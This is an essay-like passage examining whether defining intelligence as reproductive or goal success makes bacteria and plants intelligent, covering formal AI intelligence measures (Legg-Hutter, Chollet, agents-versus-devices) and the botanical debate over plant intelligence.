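McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a goal as an event called "success" in an environment that the agent may only be imagining. An ideal agent maximises the probability that success happens at least once. They show that for every deterministic policy (one that never acts at random), there is an imagined environment in which that policy is the only best one. This can be an environment where any departure from the policy makes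 success permanently impossible. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means we cannot distinguish agents from other systems by whether they are optimal for some goal.

They also suspect that explaining a real agent in this way would rarely be useful. To write down the goal of doing whatever the moth does, we would first need a complete description of the moth's behaviour, and the goal would add nothing to that description.

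The fitness definition prevents this trick by fixing the utility function in advance. A moth that dies circling a lamp does not count as successful, because it can lay no more eggs. But using this definition may mean judging agents by a goal they do not have. In 2025 Jessica Taylor, who works on the theory of AI agents, illustrated this problem with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would be a mistake to call the machine stupid for producing few staples. Likewise, it is a mistake to call a mathematician unintelligent for having no children if they did not want any.

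Taylor proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's tendency to achieve goals that are useful for almost any final goal, such as obtaining energy. A paperclip maker and a staple maker could both score highly. An agent that wanted only to die as soon as possible would score badly even if it succeeded, so the measure is not completely neutral between goals. The measure might also count bacteria as intelligent, since cyanobacteria capture large amounts of energy from sunlight.

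### When a goal predicts better than a mechanism

Another approach is to ask which goal, if any, helps an observer to predict the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires rather than predicting its behaviour from its physical make-up. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used Dennett's idea to complete John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's test is that a system seeks goals if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat can pass or fail depending on the observer. A resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms at 20 degrees, while a technician repairing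 it needs to know about its switches. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) defends a similar view, that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if an observer predicts it from a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer predicts it from a goal. The calculation has four steps:

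1. The observer records what the system sensed and what it did.
2. The observer lists possible mechanical rules and gives each one a weight. Each rule assigns a probability to the recorded actions, and the weighted average of these probabilities is D.
3. The observer lists possible utility functions and weights them too. For each one, the observer works out the best action at every step and assumes that the system takes it except for occasional mistakes, at an unknown rate. The weighted average of the resulting probabilities is G.
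4. The observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then G / (G + D).

Giving smaller weights to goals with longer descriptions can deal with the moth's made-to-measure utility function. That function has to list everything the moth does, so it counts for very little, while a short goal that predicts a lot of behaviour counts for much more. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. Its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. This is a reason to treat the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the position on the board. There is less reason to treat a stone as one, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls in a parabola.

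They tried the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 10^14 rules. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the four balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. The odds also favoured a device when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, although an observer might have said it wanted to avoid walls.

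A triangle could make mistakes and still be classified as an agent. One took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because a simple rule would have been unlikely to get it there at all. Another headed for one balloon and then switched to a different one. It was classified as an agent only when the calculation allowed for agents changing their goals. A triangle that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, mainly because neither the agent description nor the device description predicted its movement well.

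These results depend on which rules and goals the observer considers. Avoiding walls, for example, was not among the four goals. Orseau and colleagues also discuss a more general version that covers every computable rule, but its results depend critically on the choice of weights. If the weights ignore computing time, a mechanical rule can imitate any agent with a limited extra penalty. If they penalise devices for computing time but not agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Their theorem shows that a suitable goal always exists, but not that it is simple, so it challenges the method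 without refuting it.

### Applying the test to a bacterium

Orseau and colleagues' formulas are easy to apply to a bacterium swimming towards sugar, although they did not test living things. Suppose a cell makes ten choices between swimming on and tumbling while the sugar is increasing, and tumbles once. It makes ten more while the sugar is decreasing, and tumbles three times. Under the device description, the cell has one tumbling rate when sugar is increasing and another when it is decreasing. Under the agent description, the cell wants sugar, so its best action is to swim on when sugar is increasing and to tumble when it is decreasing.

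If all rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular record of T choices, k of them of one kind, is:

1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of T. The device description uses the formula once for each situation, which gives 1/110 × 1/1,320, or about one in 145,000. The agent description uses the number of times the cell took the best action, 12 out of 20 (nine when sugar was increasing and three when it was decreasing), which gives about one in 2.6 million. The odds are 18 to one in favour of a device, a probability of about 95%.

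A cell that took the best action all 20 times would instead have an 85% probability of being an agent, because a single goal would predict everything it did. The result for the more realistic cell also depends on how we model mistakes. If we allow the agent one rate of mistakes when sugar is increasing and another when it is decreasing, the two descriptions give exactly the same probability, and the test is inconclusive. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, regard the thermostat as a similar borderline case, because its two descriptions are about equally simple. The test would therefore either classify the bacterium as a device or be inconclusive, unless the bacterium's behaviour were much more consistent than in this example.

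This calculation treated sugar as the cell's goal. Using expected fitness instead would not change the numbers, because following the sugar is also the cell's best way to leave descendants. The two goals lead to different predictions only where they conflict, as with the beetle on the bottle. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. This can be predicted from a description of its receptors but not from the goal of leaving descendants. So even an observer who treated the bacterium as an agent would have little reason to choose reproduction as its goal.

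*Discovering Agents* proposes a different test, by which a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

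Natural selection plays a similar part for bacteria. If sugar became poisonous, a cell that had inherited the old policy would probably swim towards it and die, but over many generations selection would favour cells that stayed away. By this test, reproduction is more plausibly the goal of a lineage and the selection acting on it, taken together, than of a single cell. But the comparison with designers is imperfect, because designers can plan for a change, while selection acts only after some cells have failed to reproduce.

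## Amended definitions meant to exclude bacteria

Someone who defends the fitness definition but agrees that bacteria are not intelligent can add a condition that bacteria fail to meet. Researchers have suggested requiring success in many environments, success among other evolving agents, efficient learning, or the ability to change or choose one's surroundings. Most of these ideas come from work on measuring machine intelligence, so they need some adjustment before they apply to organisms. Reproduction must also still influence the result, because otherwise the new condition replaces the fitness definition instead of improving it.

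### Success in many environments

A bacterium that thrives in the gut may do badly in most other places. A natural way to exclude it is to require success in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter do. Their formula for an agent's intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent's policy, and **Υ(π)** is its intelligence.
- **μ** is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each perception and reward after everything that has happened so far. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
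- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the policy earns in that environment on average. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some idealised computer, the reference machine.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth.

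Agents that do only one thing well get a low score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a high reward at chess but little elsewhere, and chess has a small weight because it is complex. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner would score higher, even one that just records which rewards followed each action, takes the most promising action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. A defender of the fitness definition would want a crow to outscore a bacterium for the same reason.

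Replacing reward with offspring turns the formula into a fitness definition. V(π, μ) becomes the expected number of offspring as a share of the most that any policy could produce in that environment. The goal is then always reproduction, so the definition is less broad than the original.

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist with one fixed response does very well at home and badly elsewhere, while a learner does fairly well everywhere:

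| Environment | Weight | Specialist's share of possible offspring | Learner's share of possible offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| First unfamiliar environment | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second unfamiliar environment | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.5, and the learner wins with 0.6. But if the home environment has weight w and the other two share the rest, the specialist scores 0.1 + 0.8w, which is more than 0.6 whenever w is above 0.625.

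A small change in the environments' complexity is enough to reverse the result, even if neither organism changes. The weights in the table correspond to complexities of one, two and two bits. If each unfamiliar environment took one more bit to describe, the weights would be 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, and the specialist would score higher, by 0.475 to 0.45.

Biologists might prefer to weight environments by how often the organisms meet them. If both organisms spend 95% of their time in their home environment, the specialist scores 0.86 and the learner 0.6. This weighted score is the organisms' expected fitness in their usual surroundings, so the ranking objection applies again. To put the learner ahead, a defender has to give a lot of weight to environments that the organisms rarely meet, although success there has little effect on how many descendants they leave.

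### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. But a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor if both machines were simple.

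Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be extreme. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world where any departure from that policy brings zero reward forever. The measure gives this world so much weight that no other policy can score much higher than the chosen one. The same construction would work for a simplified bacterium that always swims on when sugar is increasing and always tumbles when it is decreasing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

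One can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they report that no one has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. We could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Some evidence suggests that ordinary choices cause less trouble. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that drew environments at random from the programs of one simple machine. The test gave sensible results, and minor modifications to the machine did not change their overall pattern. However, the researchers tried only this basic design.

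Even with a fixed reference machine, simple environments determine nearly all of an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in them hardly affects its score. This could help bacteria, because a very simple program can outperform the smartest human at many simple tasks, according to *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011). One remedy is to ignore environments below some level of complexity, but the cut-off would be arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to find the highest complexity at which an agent still does clearly better than chance.

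Researchers have seen a similar problem in practice. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) reports that humans usually scored about the same as fairly simple learning algorithms in an early test based on these ideas. In the test, an agent moved between connected cells in which two characters, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards.

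A high score for breadth does not require learning either. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score close to the maximum by memorising what the ideal agent would do for a long enough period, because their version gives little weight to rewards in the distant future. The table of memorised responses would be enormous, but inherited rules can be much simpler. *E. coli*, for example, inherits the ability to switch to digesting lactose when glucose runs out. An organism with many such rules could do well in many environments without learning anything.

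A defender could avoid reference machines by using real habitats, but the weights would still need a justification. Weighting by area would favour fish over crows, since oceans cover about 71% of the Earth. Crows would do badly in the ocean because they cannot breathe underwater, which has little to do with their policy. The Legg-Hutter formula avoids this difficulty because its agent has no body and only exchanges signals with an environment outside it. Organisms and their offspring are part of their environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes a measure for agents fully inside their environment, which runs them, can modify them and limits their time and space. A measure based on offspring would need something similar, since an organism can starve or be eaten.

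### Success among other evolving agents

Few of Legg and Hutter's environments contain other agents, and on many reference machines the probability of meeting one is almost zero. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare testing intelligence this way to testing it for life on Mars. They argue that intelligence evolved through interaction with other living things, citing a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues. In that study, chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did better on social tasks.

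Their alternative is the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", after the two naturalists who proposed natural selection. It is a procedure for generating environments whose inhabitants become more capable over time:

1. Choose an environment at random, with simple ones the most likely, and fill it with agents chosen in the same way. All the agents have the same senses and the same possible actions.
2. Let the agents interact, and record the average reward of each one so far. This average, R, lies between −1 and 1.
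3. Remove each agent with a probability that is lower for agents with higher average rewards, and replace those that die with new agents.
4. Occasionally replace the whole environment but keep the agents, so that those suited to only one environment do not last.
5. Repeat from the second step. After more rounds, the surviving agents should be harder to compete or cooperate with.

One possible rule for the probability of dying in each round is:

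d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

Here δ and ε are small constants. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, an agent that always earns the maximum reward has a 1% chance of dying in each round, while one that averages zero reward has a 6% chance. The first agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds, and the second has a 0.2% chance.

The procedure borrows selection from biology but leaves out reproduction, inheritance and mutation, so an agent succeeds by earning rewards and staying in the population rather than by leaving descendants. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain that many species greatly outnumber humans although their individual members adapt poorly. They say cockroaches and some bacteria may be highly adaptable only as species. Giving every agent the same body solves part of this problem, because a hard shell or rapid cell division can no longer make up for a poor policy.

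A defender could bring reproduction back into the definition by letting agents with higher rewards leave more copies of themselves. Fitness would then matter again, but only among agents with identical bodies. To compare a crow with a bacterium, we would have to separate each organism's policy from the body it controls, and it is unclear what would be left of the bacterium's policy without its receptors.

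It is also unclear whether bacteria would fail. They have evolved for billions of years alongside competing bacteria, viruses that infect them and organisms that eat them, so they would qualify if doing well among other evolving agents were enough for intelligence. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues observe that success among bacteria or sea sponges is not what people usually mean by social intelligence. But if the other agents have to be intelligent, we need to know which agents are intelligent before we can use the test. The Darwin-Wallace distribution avoids this circularity by starting with mostly simple agents and letting selection raise the standard.

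However, selection improves whatever earns rewards, which may not be intelligence. In experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, competing agents that enter the same cell split its reward equally. A crowd can therefore lower an agent's score even if its members move at random, just as a crowd of bacteria leaves less sugar for each bacterium. The researchers wanted to know whether an environment becomes difficult because it contains many agents or because those agents are intelligent.

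Hernández-Orallo and colleagues place a further condition on social intelligence that would exclude bacteria. Individuals must form mental representations of others and use them to anticipate or influence what those others do. Responses that genes fix in advance, such as an anteater's behaviour towards its prey, do not count. The condition concerns how an individual produces its behaviour, so it would not matter how many evolving neighbours the bacteria had.

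Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly. It still has the problem of choosing reference machines, and the user must also choose the number of agents, the number of rounds, the risk of death and the rate at which environments change. As a practical substitute, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend testing agents in simple environments and using the most successful ones as the other agents at the next level. They accept that a highly intelligent agent might score worse at a low level than a less intelligent one, and suggest giving it further chances at higher levels.

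### Efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that separates skill from the ability to acquire skills. People who play chess well must have learned to, since nobody is born knowing the rules, but a chess program may play well only because engineers gave it a good method. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers and treats the program as their product. By the same reasoning, a bacterium's rule for finding sugar is a product of natural selection, so the rule's success is not evidence that the bacterium is intelligent.

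Chollet's measure averages the following score over a chosen set of tasks and over the possible courses of training for each task:

Score = ω × θ × G / (P + E)

- **θ** is the level of skill that the system reaches, and **ω** is the value that the evaluator places on that level of skill at that task.
- **P** stands for priors, meaning the share of the solution that the system already has when it starts.
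- **E** is experience, meaning the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns, on the same scale as P.
- **G** is the difficulty of generalising. It is the share of the solution that is still missing if we combine what the system had at the start with the simplest behaviour that would have worked perfectly during training.

Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Suppose the shortest program that solves a foraging task is 1,000 bits long. One bird hatches with 950 bits of the solution and gets the remaining 50 from experience, so P is 0.95 and E is 0.05. Another hatches with 200 bits and gets 800 from experience, so P is 0.2 and E is 0.8. The birds end up equally skilful and leave the same number of offspring.

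The two birds differ in how much they had to work out beyond their training. Suppose ω and θ are both 1, and G is 0.02 for the first bird, which had little left to learn, and 0.3 for the second. The birds then score 0.02 and 0.3. A bird that hatched with the complete solution would score zero, because it would have nothing left to learn. Chollet's measure therefore distinguishes an instinct from a learned solution, whereas the fitness definition gives all three birds the same score.

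Chollet's condition also excludes the bacterium, at least when it swims towards sugar, because the bacterium inherits its rule for when to tumble. The condition is stricter than some biologists' requirement that an organism vary its behaviour within its lifetime. The speed of learning also matters. If two animals each get a hundred trials and one learns everything it needs in the first ten, the measure counts only those ten as its experience, but counts all hundred for an animal that needs them all.

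Inherited knowledge can be hard to separate from the ability to learn, and Chollet admits that the boundary is partly subjective. No system can learn from data without making some assumptions about it, and humans seem to be born with basic expectations about objects, other agents, numbers and space. Chollet counts this knowledge in P, which lowers the score, but treats inherited strategies for learning as part of intelligence. Natural selection can therefore make a species more intelligent by improving how its members learn, but not by supplying them with answers.

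No one can calculate the length of the shortest program that solves a task, either. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems with similar priors on tasks that are new to them, which is hard to arrange with animals. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, had bent straight wire into hooks to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Her solution looked original because wire does not occur in the wild. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend plant stems when they make tools. Inherited tendencies may therefore explain more of Betty's hook-making than they first appeared to, which would raise P and lower the score.

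Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But they object to counting computing resources, whereas Chollet counts information. Legg and Hutter's measure already favours agents that learn quickly from data, although it deducts nothing for inherited knowledge.

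Efficiency alone would not exclude bacteria. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) also considers how difficult goals are and how efficiently they are reached, but treats intelligence as a property of all systems, including nonliving physical ones. Hochberg distinguishes "solving" (resolving uncertainty about the next step) from "planning" (dividing a complex goal into smaller ones). In this theory, every system does some solving, so bacteria count as intelligent. Chollet's measure excludes bacteria's inherited responses because it requires learning and discounts what the learner started with.

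Reproduction could enter Chollet's formula only through ω, the value of each task. Chollet recommends choosing tasks that matter to humans, but a defender of the fitness definition could value each skill by how much it increases expected offspring. A crow would then get credit for finding food but not for playing chess. A mule would score zero however quickly it learned, because no skill increases its number of offspring. If ω does not depend on reproduction, the mule can score well, but the measure is no longer a version of the fitness definition. Hochberg avoids this choice by treating survival as one goal among many and allowing for activities, such as games and art, that do not directly affect fitness.

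### Changing and choosing environments

Sternberg keeps a closer connection between intelligence and survival, so he has to explain why cockroaches, which have survived for so long as a group, are not especially intelligent. He argues that adaptive intelligence includes adaptation in the narrow sense (changing oneself to fit the environment), shaping (changing the environment to fit oneself), and selecting (finding or creating a new environment when necessary). Cockroaches can do a little shaping and selecting, but Sternberg considers humans far better at both.

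A definition that counts shaping the environment as a sign of intelligence explains why a long history is not enough for a high score, but it does not require learning. Termites belong to the same branch of the insect family tree as cockroaches, and many build mounds, largely by instinct, that protect and ventilate their nests. Under this definition, termites should rank far above other cockroaches, even if they learn no better.

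Cyanobacteria are harder to exclude because, judged by the size of the effect, they have shaped their environment more than any animal has. They release oxygen when they use sunlight to make food, and about 2.4 billion years ago oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. It now makes up about 21% of the air because of cyanobacteria and the algae and plants that came later. By comparison, humans have raised the concentration of carbon dioxide from about 0.028% to a little over 0.042%.

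Sternberg could reply that the environment has to change in a way that suits the organism. Oxygen is a waste product of cyanobacteria, and it damages the enzyme that many of them use to get nitrogen from the air. Some species had to adapt by evolving special cells that keep oxygen away from the enzyme. But oxygen also helped cyanobacteria. It formed the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and they use it to release energy from food in the dark. They have also survived, so it is hard to say that the change was bad for them overall.

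A stronger reply is that shaping counts only if the organism can anticipate the result. This would exclude cyanobacteria but include a person who builds a house before winter. But Sternberg's definition does not state this condition, which concerns how the organism chooses its actions. The condition would also exclude some of the largest changes humans have made, since the people who first burned coal in factories did not intend to warm the planet.

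Requiring an organism to select its environment raises the same difficulty. *E. coli* moves from places with little sugar towards places with more, so in a literal sense it finds a better environment. We could require the organism to compare several places before it moves, but this too would test how it makes decisions, not how well it reproduces.

Unlike the measures from AI research, Sternberg's definition gives survival a direct role, which can count against humans. He lists nuclear weapons and air pollution, which is linked to about 4.2 million deaths a year, among the products of human cleverness that threaten our species. A person who designed a weapon that killed everyone would show great technical ability but very low adaptive intelligence. Sternberg thinks bacteria and cockroaches will almost certainly outlast us. If humans destroy themselves, their power to shape the environment,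 which was supposed to place them above cockroaches, will have lowered their adaptive intelligence.

### Five cases compared

The following table gives rough verdicts for five cases. The machine is one that learns new tasks quickly but never makes copies of itself.

| Case | Many environments, with offspring as the score | Success among evolving agents with identical bodies | Efficient learning | Changing and choosing environments |
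|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Low, unless its usual environment has most of the weight | Low if success requires anticipating other agents | Zero or close to it for swimming towards sugar | High for cyanobacteria if the size of the effect is what matters |
| Cockroach | Fairly high, since cockroaches live in many places and eat many foods | Probably low | Above zero, since cockroaches can learn to link a smell with food | Low |
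| Crow | Fairly high on land | Probably high | High if its solutions are not mostly inherited | Moderate, since crows build nests and move into towns |
| Human | High on land | High | High | Very high, but changes that threaten survival count against it |
| Machine without offspring | Zero | Can be high | Can be high | Zero, unless it helps some lineage to survive |

Requiring success in a wide range of environments does little to separate cockroaches from crows if success is still measured by offspring. Cockroaches can live in forests, sewers and heated kitchens, and a single female can produce hundreds of young. Requiring efficient learning separates the two more clearly, but only because that criterion doesn't depend on how many young they have.

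The machine does well on the two measures that do not count offspring, which also have the clearest grounds for excluding bacteria. A childless mathematician whose work helps no relatives has the same pattern of scores. A defender could treat machines separately, as Albus did when he let designers choose the machines' goals, but a definition of intelligence for living things must still cover the mathematician.

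## Biologists who accept that all living things are intelligent, and their critics

Amended definitions exclude bacteria by adding a test that has little to do with offspring. Some writers see no need for such a test. They accept that every living thing is intelligent and deny that this is absurd. Most of the argument has been about plants, because botanists have used a definition of this kind in research papers for more than twenty years.

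### Survival as success

In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) writes, "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." Bruiger argues that life's ultimate goal is its own continuance, so all living things are "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". Reflexes and instincts count too, as long as they serve the organism. Bruiger admits that this sounds trivial but thinks it matters, because people formed their ideas of intelligence from organisms, which natural selection had shaped. If intelligence were defined without reference to organisms or humans, Bruiger argues, only the laws of physics would limit what could count as intelligent.

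The definition counts both crows and mosses as intelligent, but it excludes tools. In Bruiger's account, an organism maintains itself with its own energy and depends on its surroundings, so what happens there matters to it. A guided missile pursues a target, but the goal and the intelligence belong to the people who built it. Bruiger concludes that a machine with human-level general abilities might have to be an artificial organism, with purposes of its own that could conflict with ours.

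Bruiger still needs a way to compare species. To explain why they have not all evolved bigger brains, Bruiger says that each is smart enough for its niche, and that "general intelligence" needs brain tissue that uses a lot of resources and is useful mainly in unstable conditions. Bruiger thus uses "general intelligence" to draw the distinctions that most people draw with "intelligence". Bruiger also warns against explaining behaviour by a capacity that we infer from the same behaviour, and the warning also applies to explaining survival by an ability to survive.

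In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future, and argues that prediction is fundamental to life as well as to brains. By that standard *E. coli* is slightly intelligent, since it uses a rise in sugar over the last few seconds as a rough guide to where more sugar lies. Life and intelligence then go together because staying alive requires prediction, not because "intelligent" means "surviving". Finding an organism that predicts nothing could in principle disprove the claim, but the claim becomes hard to test if any useful reaction counts as a prediction.

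### Stenhouse's definition

Trewavas, the Edinburgh plant biologist, took a more demanding definition from a book about animals. In *The Evolution of Intelligence* (1974), Stenhouse defined intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual. In a September 2026 article, Trewavas explains why Stenhouse made variability part of the definition. Research on animal behaviour at the time centred on instinct, which many took to be a rigid inherited pattern. But H. S. Jennings had reported in 1906 that even the reactions of protozoa vary within wide limits, and Daniel Lehrman had argued in 1953 that supposed instincts depend on learning and development.

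"Adaptive" here means that the behaviour raises the probability of survival, so the definition does not require counting offspring. A plant that responds well to drought qualifies even if it then burns in a wildfire and leaves no seeds. A thick seed coat does not, because it is not behaviour and does not change with circumstances.

Trewavas's main example comes from the ecologist Sonia Sultan, who grew seedlings of the weed *Polygonum cespitosum* in dry soil and in shade. The plants came from inbred lines, so their surroundings caused most of the differences between them. In dry soil they grew far larger root systems and only a few leaves. In shade they grew much larger leaves, which partly made up for the lack of light. Trewavas calls both responses intelligent because they deal with the shortage the plant has sensed.

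A flexible plant may leave fewer descendants than a rigid one. Suppose one kind of plant always splits its growth equally between roots and leaves, while another adjusts the split to the soil. On damp soil the rigid plant leaves 100 seeds and the flexible one 90, because being able to adjust uses resources. On dry soil they leave 10 and 40. If nine seedlings in ten start out on damp soil, the rigid kind averages 91 seeds and the flexible kind 85. The rigid plant has the higher expected fitness, but only the flexible one meets Stenhouse's definition. A species could therefore survive without being intelligent, so "every surviving species is intelligent" is no longer true by definition. It could still be true in fact, if every species has some behaviour that varies in a useful way.

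Whether all living things are intelligent depends on whether intelligence requires an organism to vary only its actions or also the policy that selects them. Almost all living things vary their actions, since even a fixed policy like that of *E. coli* produces different actions in different conditions. A plant can likewise inherit the rule "if the soil is dry, grow more roots". Changing the policy itself is closer to learning, and far fewer species have shown that they can do it.

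Trewavas writes in the 2026 article that "life itself is intelligent", but also that learning and memory are the basis of all intelligent behaviour, which rules out what people used to call instinct. Both statements can be true only if everything alive learns. Trewavas adopts a very broad definition of learning, from researchers who had collected 58 others, under which a system learns when it processes information from experience and updates its own properties. Trewavas describes brief changes in the calcium inside plant cells as learning about the environment, because they differ from one environmental signal to another. These changes may be over in 20 seconds, and they are not learning in the usual sense unless they leave something behind that affects what the plant does. The claim that all life is intelligent therefore depends on broadening the meaning of "learning" as well as "intelligence".

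In the same article, Trewavas calls plants' dominance of the Earth a good measure of their "evolutionary success and intelligent capability". Plants do dominate by mass, with roughly 80% of the carbon in living things, while animals have less than 1%. But much of that carbon is in wood, and bacteria far outnumber plants. Plants also owe much of their success to photosynthesis. As Trewavas recounts, their ancestor acquired it about two billion years ago by engulfing a photosynthetic microbe, which became the chloroplast. This was not a case of an individual adjusting its behaviour. By Stenhouse's definition, Sultan's seedlings are much better evidence of intelligence than the size of the world's forests.

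### Two decades of argument about plants

Trewavas came to the subject through research on calcium in plant cells. In 1990 the Edinburgh group developed a way to detect calcium changes in these cells with aequorin, a protein that glows when it binds calcium. Touching a seemingly inactive plant changed the calcium level within an estimated tenth of a second, and the change looked much like those in animal cells. In *Aspects of Plant Intelligence*, Trewavas (2003) argued that people withhold the word "intelligence" from plants because plants stay in one place, not because anyone has properly assessed what they can do. He also predicted that using the word would help biologists understand how plants sense and transmit signals.

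The biologist Richard Firn replied the following year in *Plant Intelligence* (2004), arguing that intelligence and behaviour belong to individuals, and that the concept of an individual is not useful for plants. Trewavas had compared a plant to a democratic confederation of organs. Firn thought this implied more deliberation than plants had ever shown, and proposed a simple economic federation instead, in which a few events in particular organs and cells drive the major changes in growth. This could explain Sultan's seedlings. If dry soil slows leaf growth more than root growth, more sugar is left for the roots, and the plant changes shape without any part of it weighing the needs of the whole.

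Trewavas answered in the same journal that economic models do not fit the wild, where no environment is free of risk and the communication between organs changes with conditions. Trewavas added that a democracy needs overall government to avoid chaos. Firn argued that organs are independent mainly because they can grow in isolation on simple media. This is weak evidence, because parts that can live separately, as human skin cells can in a dish, may still act together when they are joined.

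Later research has supported Trewavas on co-ordination. Toyota and colleagues showed in 2018 that when a leaf of thale cress is wounded, the chemical glutamate sets off waves of calcium that reach distant leaves and switch on their defences. However, one organ can trigger a response in others without any decision-making, so the result also fits Firn's view that a few simple local events drive the whole plant's response.

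Firn's point about individuals raises a problem for Stenhouse's definition, which refers to "the lifetime of the individual". A strawberry plant sends out runners that take root and can live on their own. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* (2022) notes that some botanists count everything that grew from one seed as a single individual. By that count, an individual can cover a whole field. *Epigenetic Memory as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior in Clonal Plants* (2016) suggests that such plants are an especially good place to look for intelligence, and that intelligence may partly explain their ecological success. This is a proper hypothesis only if intelligence and success are separate things, since under Bruiger's definition it would be true automatically.

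In 2007 Amedeo Alpi and 35 other scientists published a letter against "plant neurobiology", a research programme that borrowed terms from the study of nervous systems. According to Rosciglione's summary in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026), they argued that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains, and that the borrowed terms cause more confusion than progress. The Society for Plant Neurobiology later became the Society for Plant Signaling and Behavior. But a definition of intelligence based on behaviour does not require neurons. Trewavas (2024), in *Plant intelligence dux*, points out that the published letter did not discuss intelligence, although an earlier version circulated by the botanist David Robinson mentioned it.

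Some of the signatories later conceded that all organisms are intelligent in a general sense. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Taiz, Alkon and colleagues observed that intelligence has many definitions and that people already speak of machine intelligence. They therefore thought it appropriate to treat intelligence more generally as the ability to receive and process information from the environment. In that sense, they wrote, one could even speak of "intelligent organelles", meaning the chloroplasts and mitochondria inside cells. Robinson, Draguhn and Taiz wrote in *Plant "intelligence" changes nothing* (2020) that plants are intelligent only in the loose sense in which phones are smart.

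Taiz and colleagues argued against the idea that the root tip is the plant's brain, using reasoning much like the triviality objection. The root tip directs the growth of neighbouring parts, but so does the shoot tip, and leaves and fruit also affect how other parts develop. If all of these are brain-like, the whole plant is a brain, and the comparison is no longer useful.

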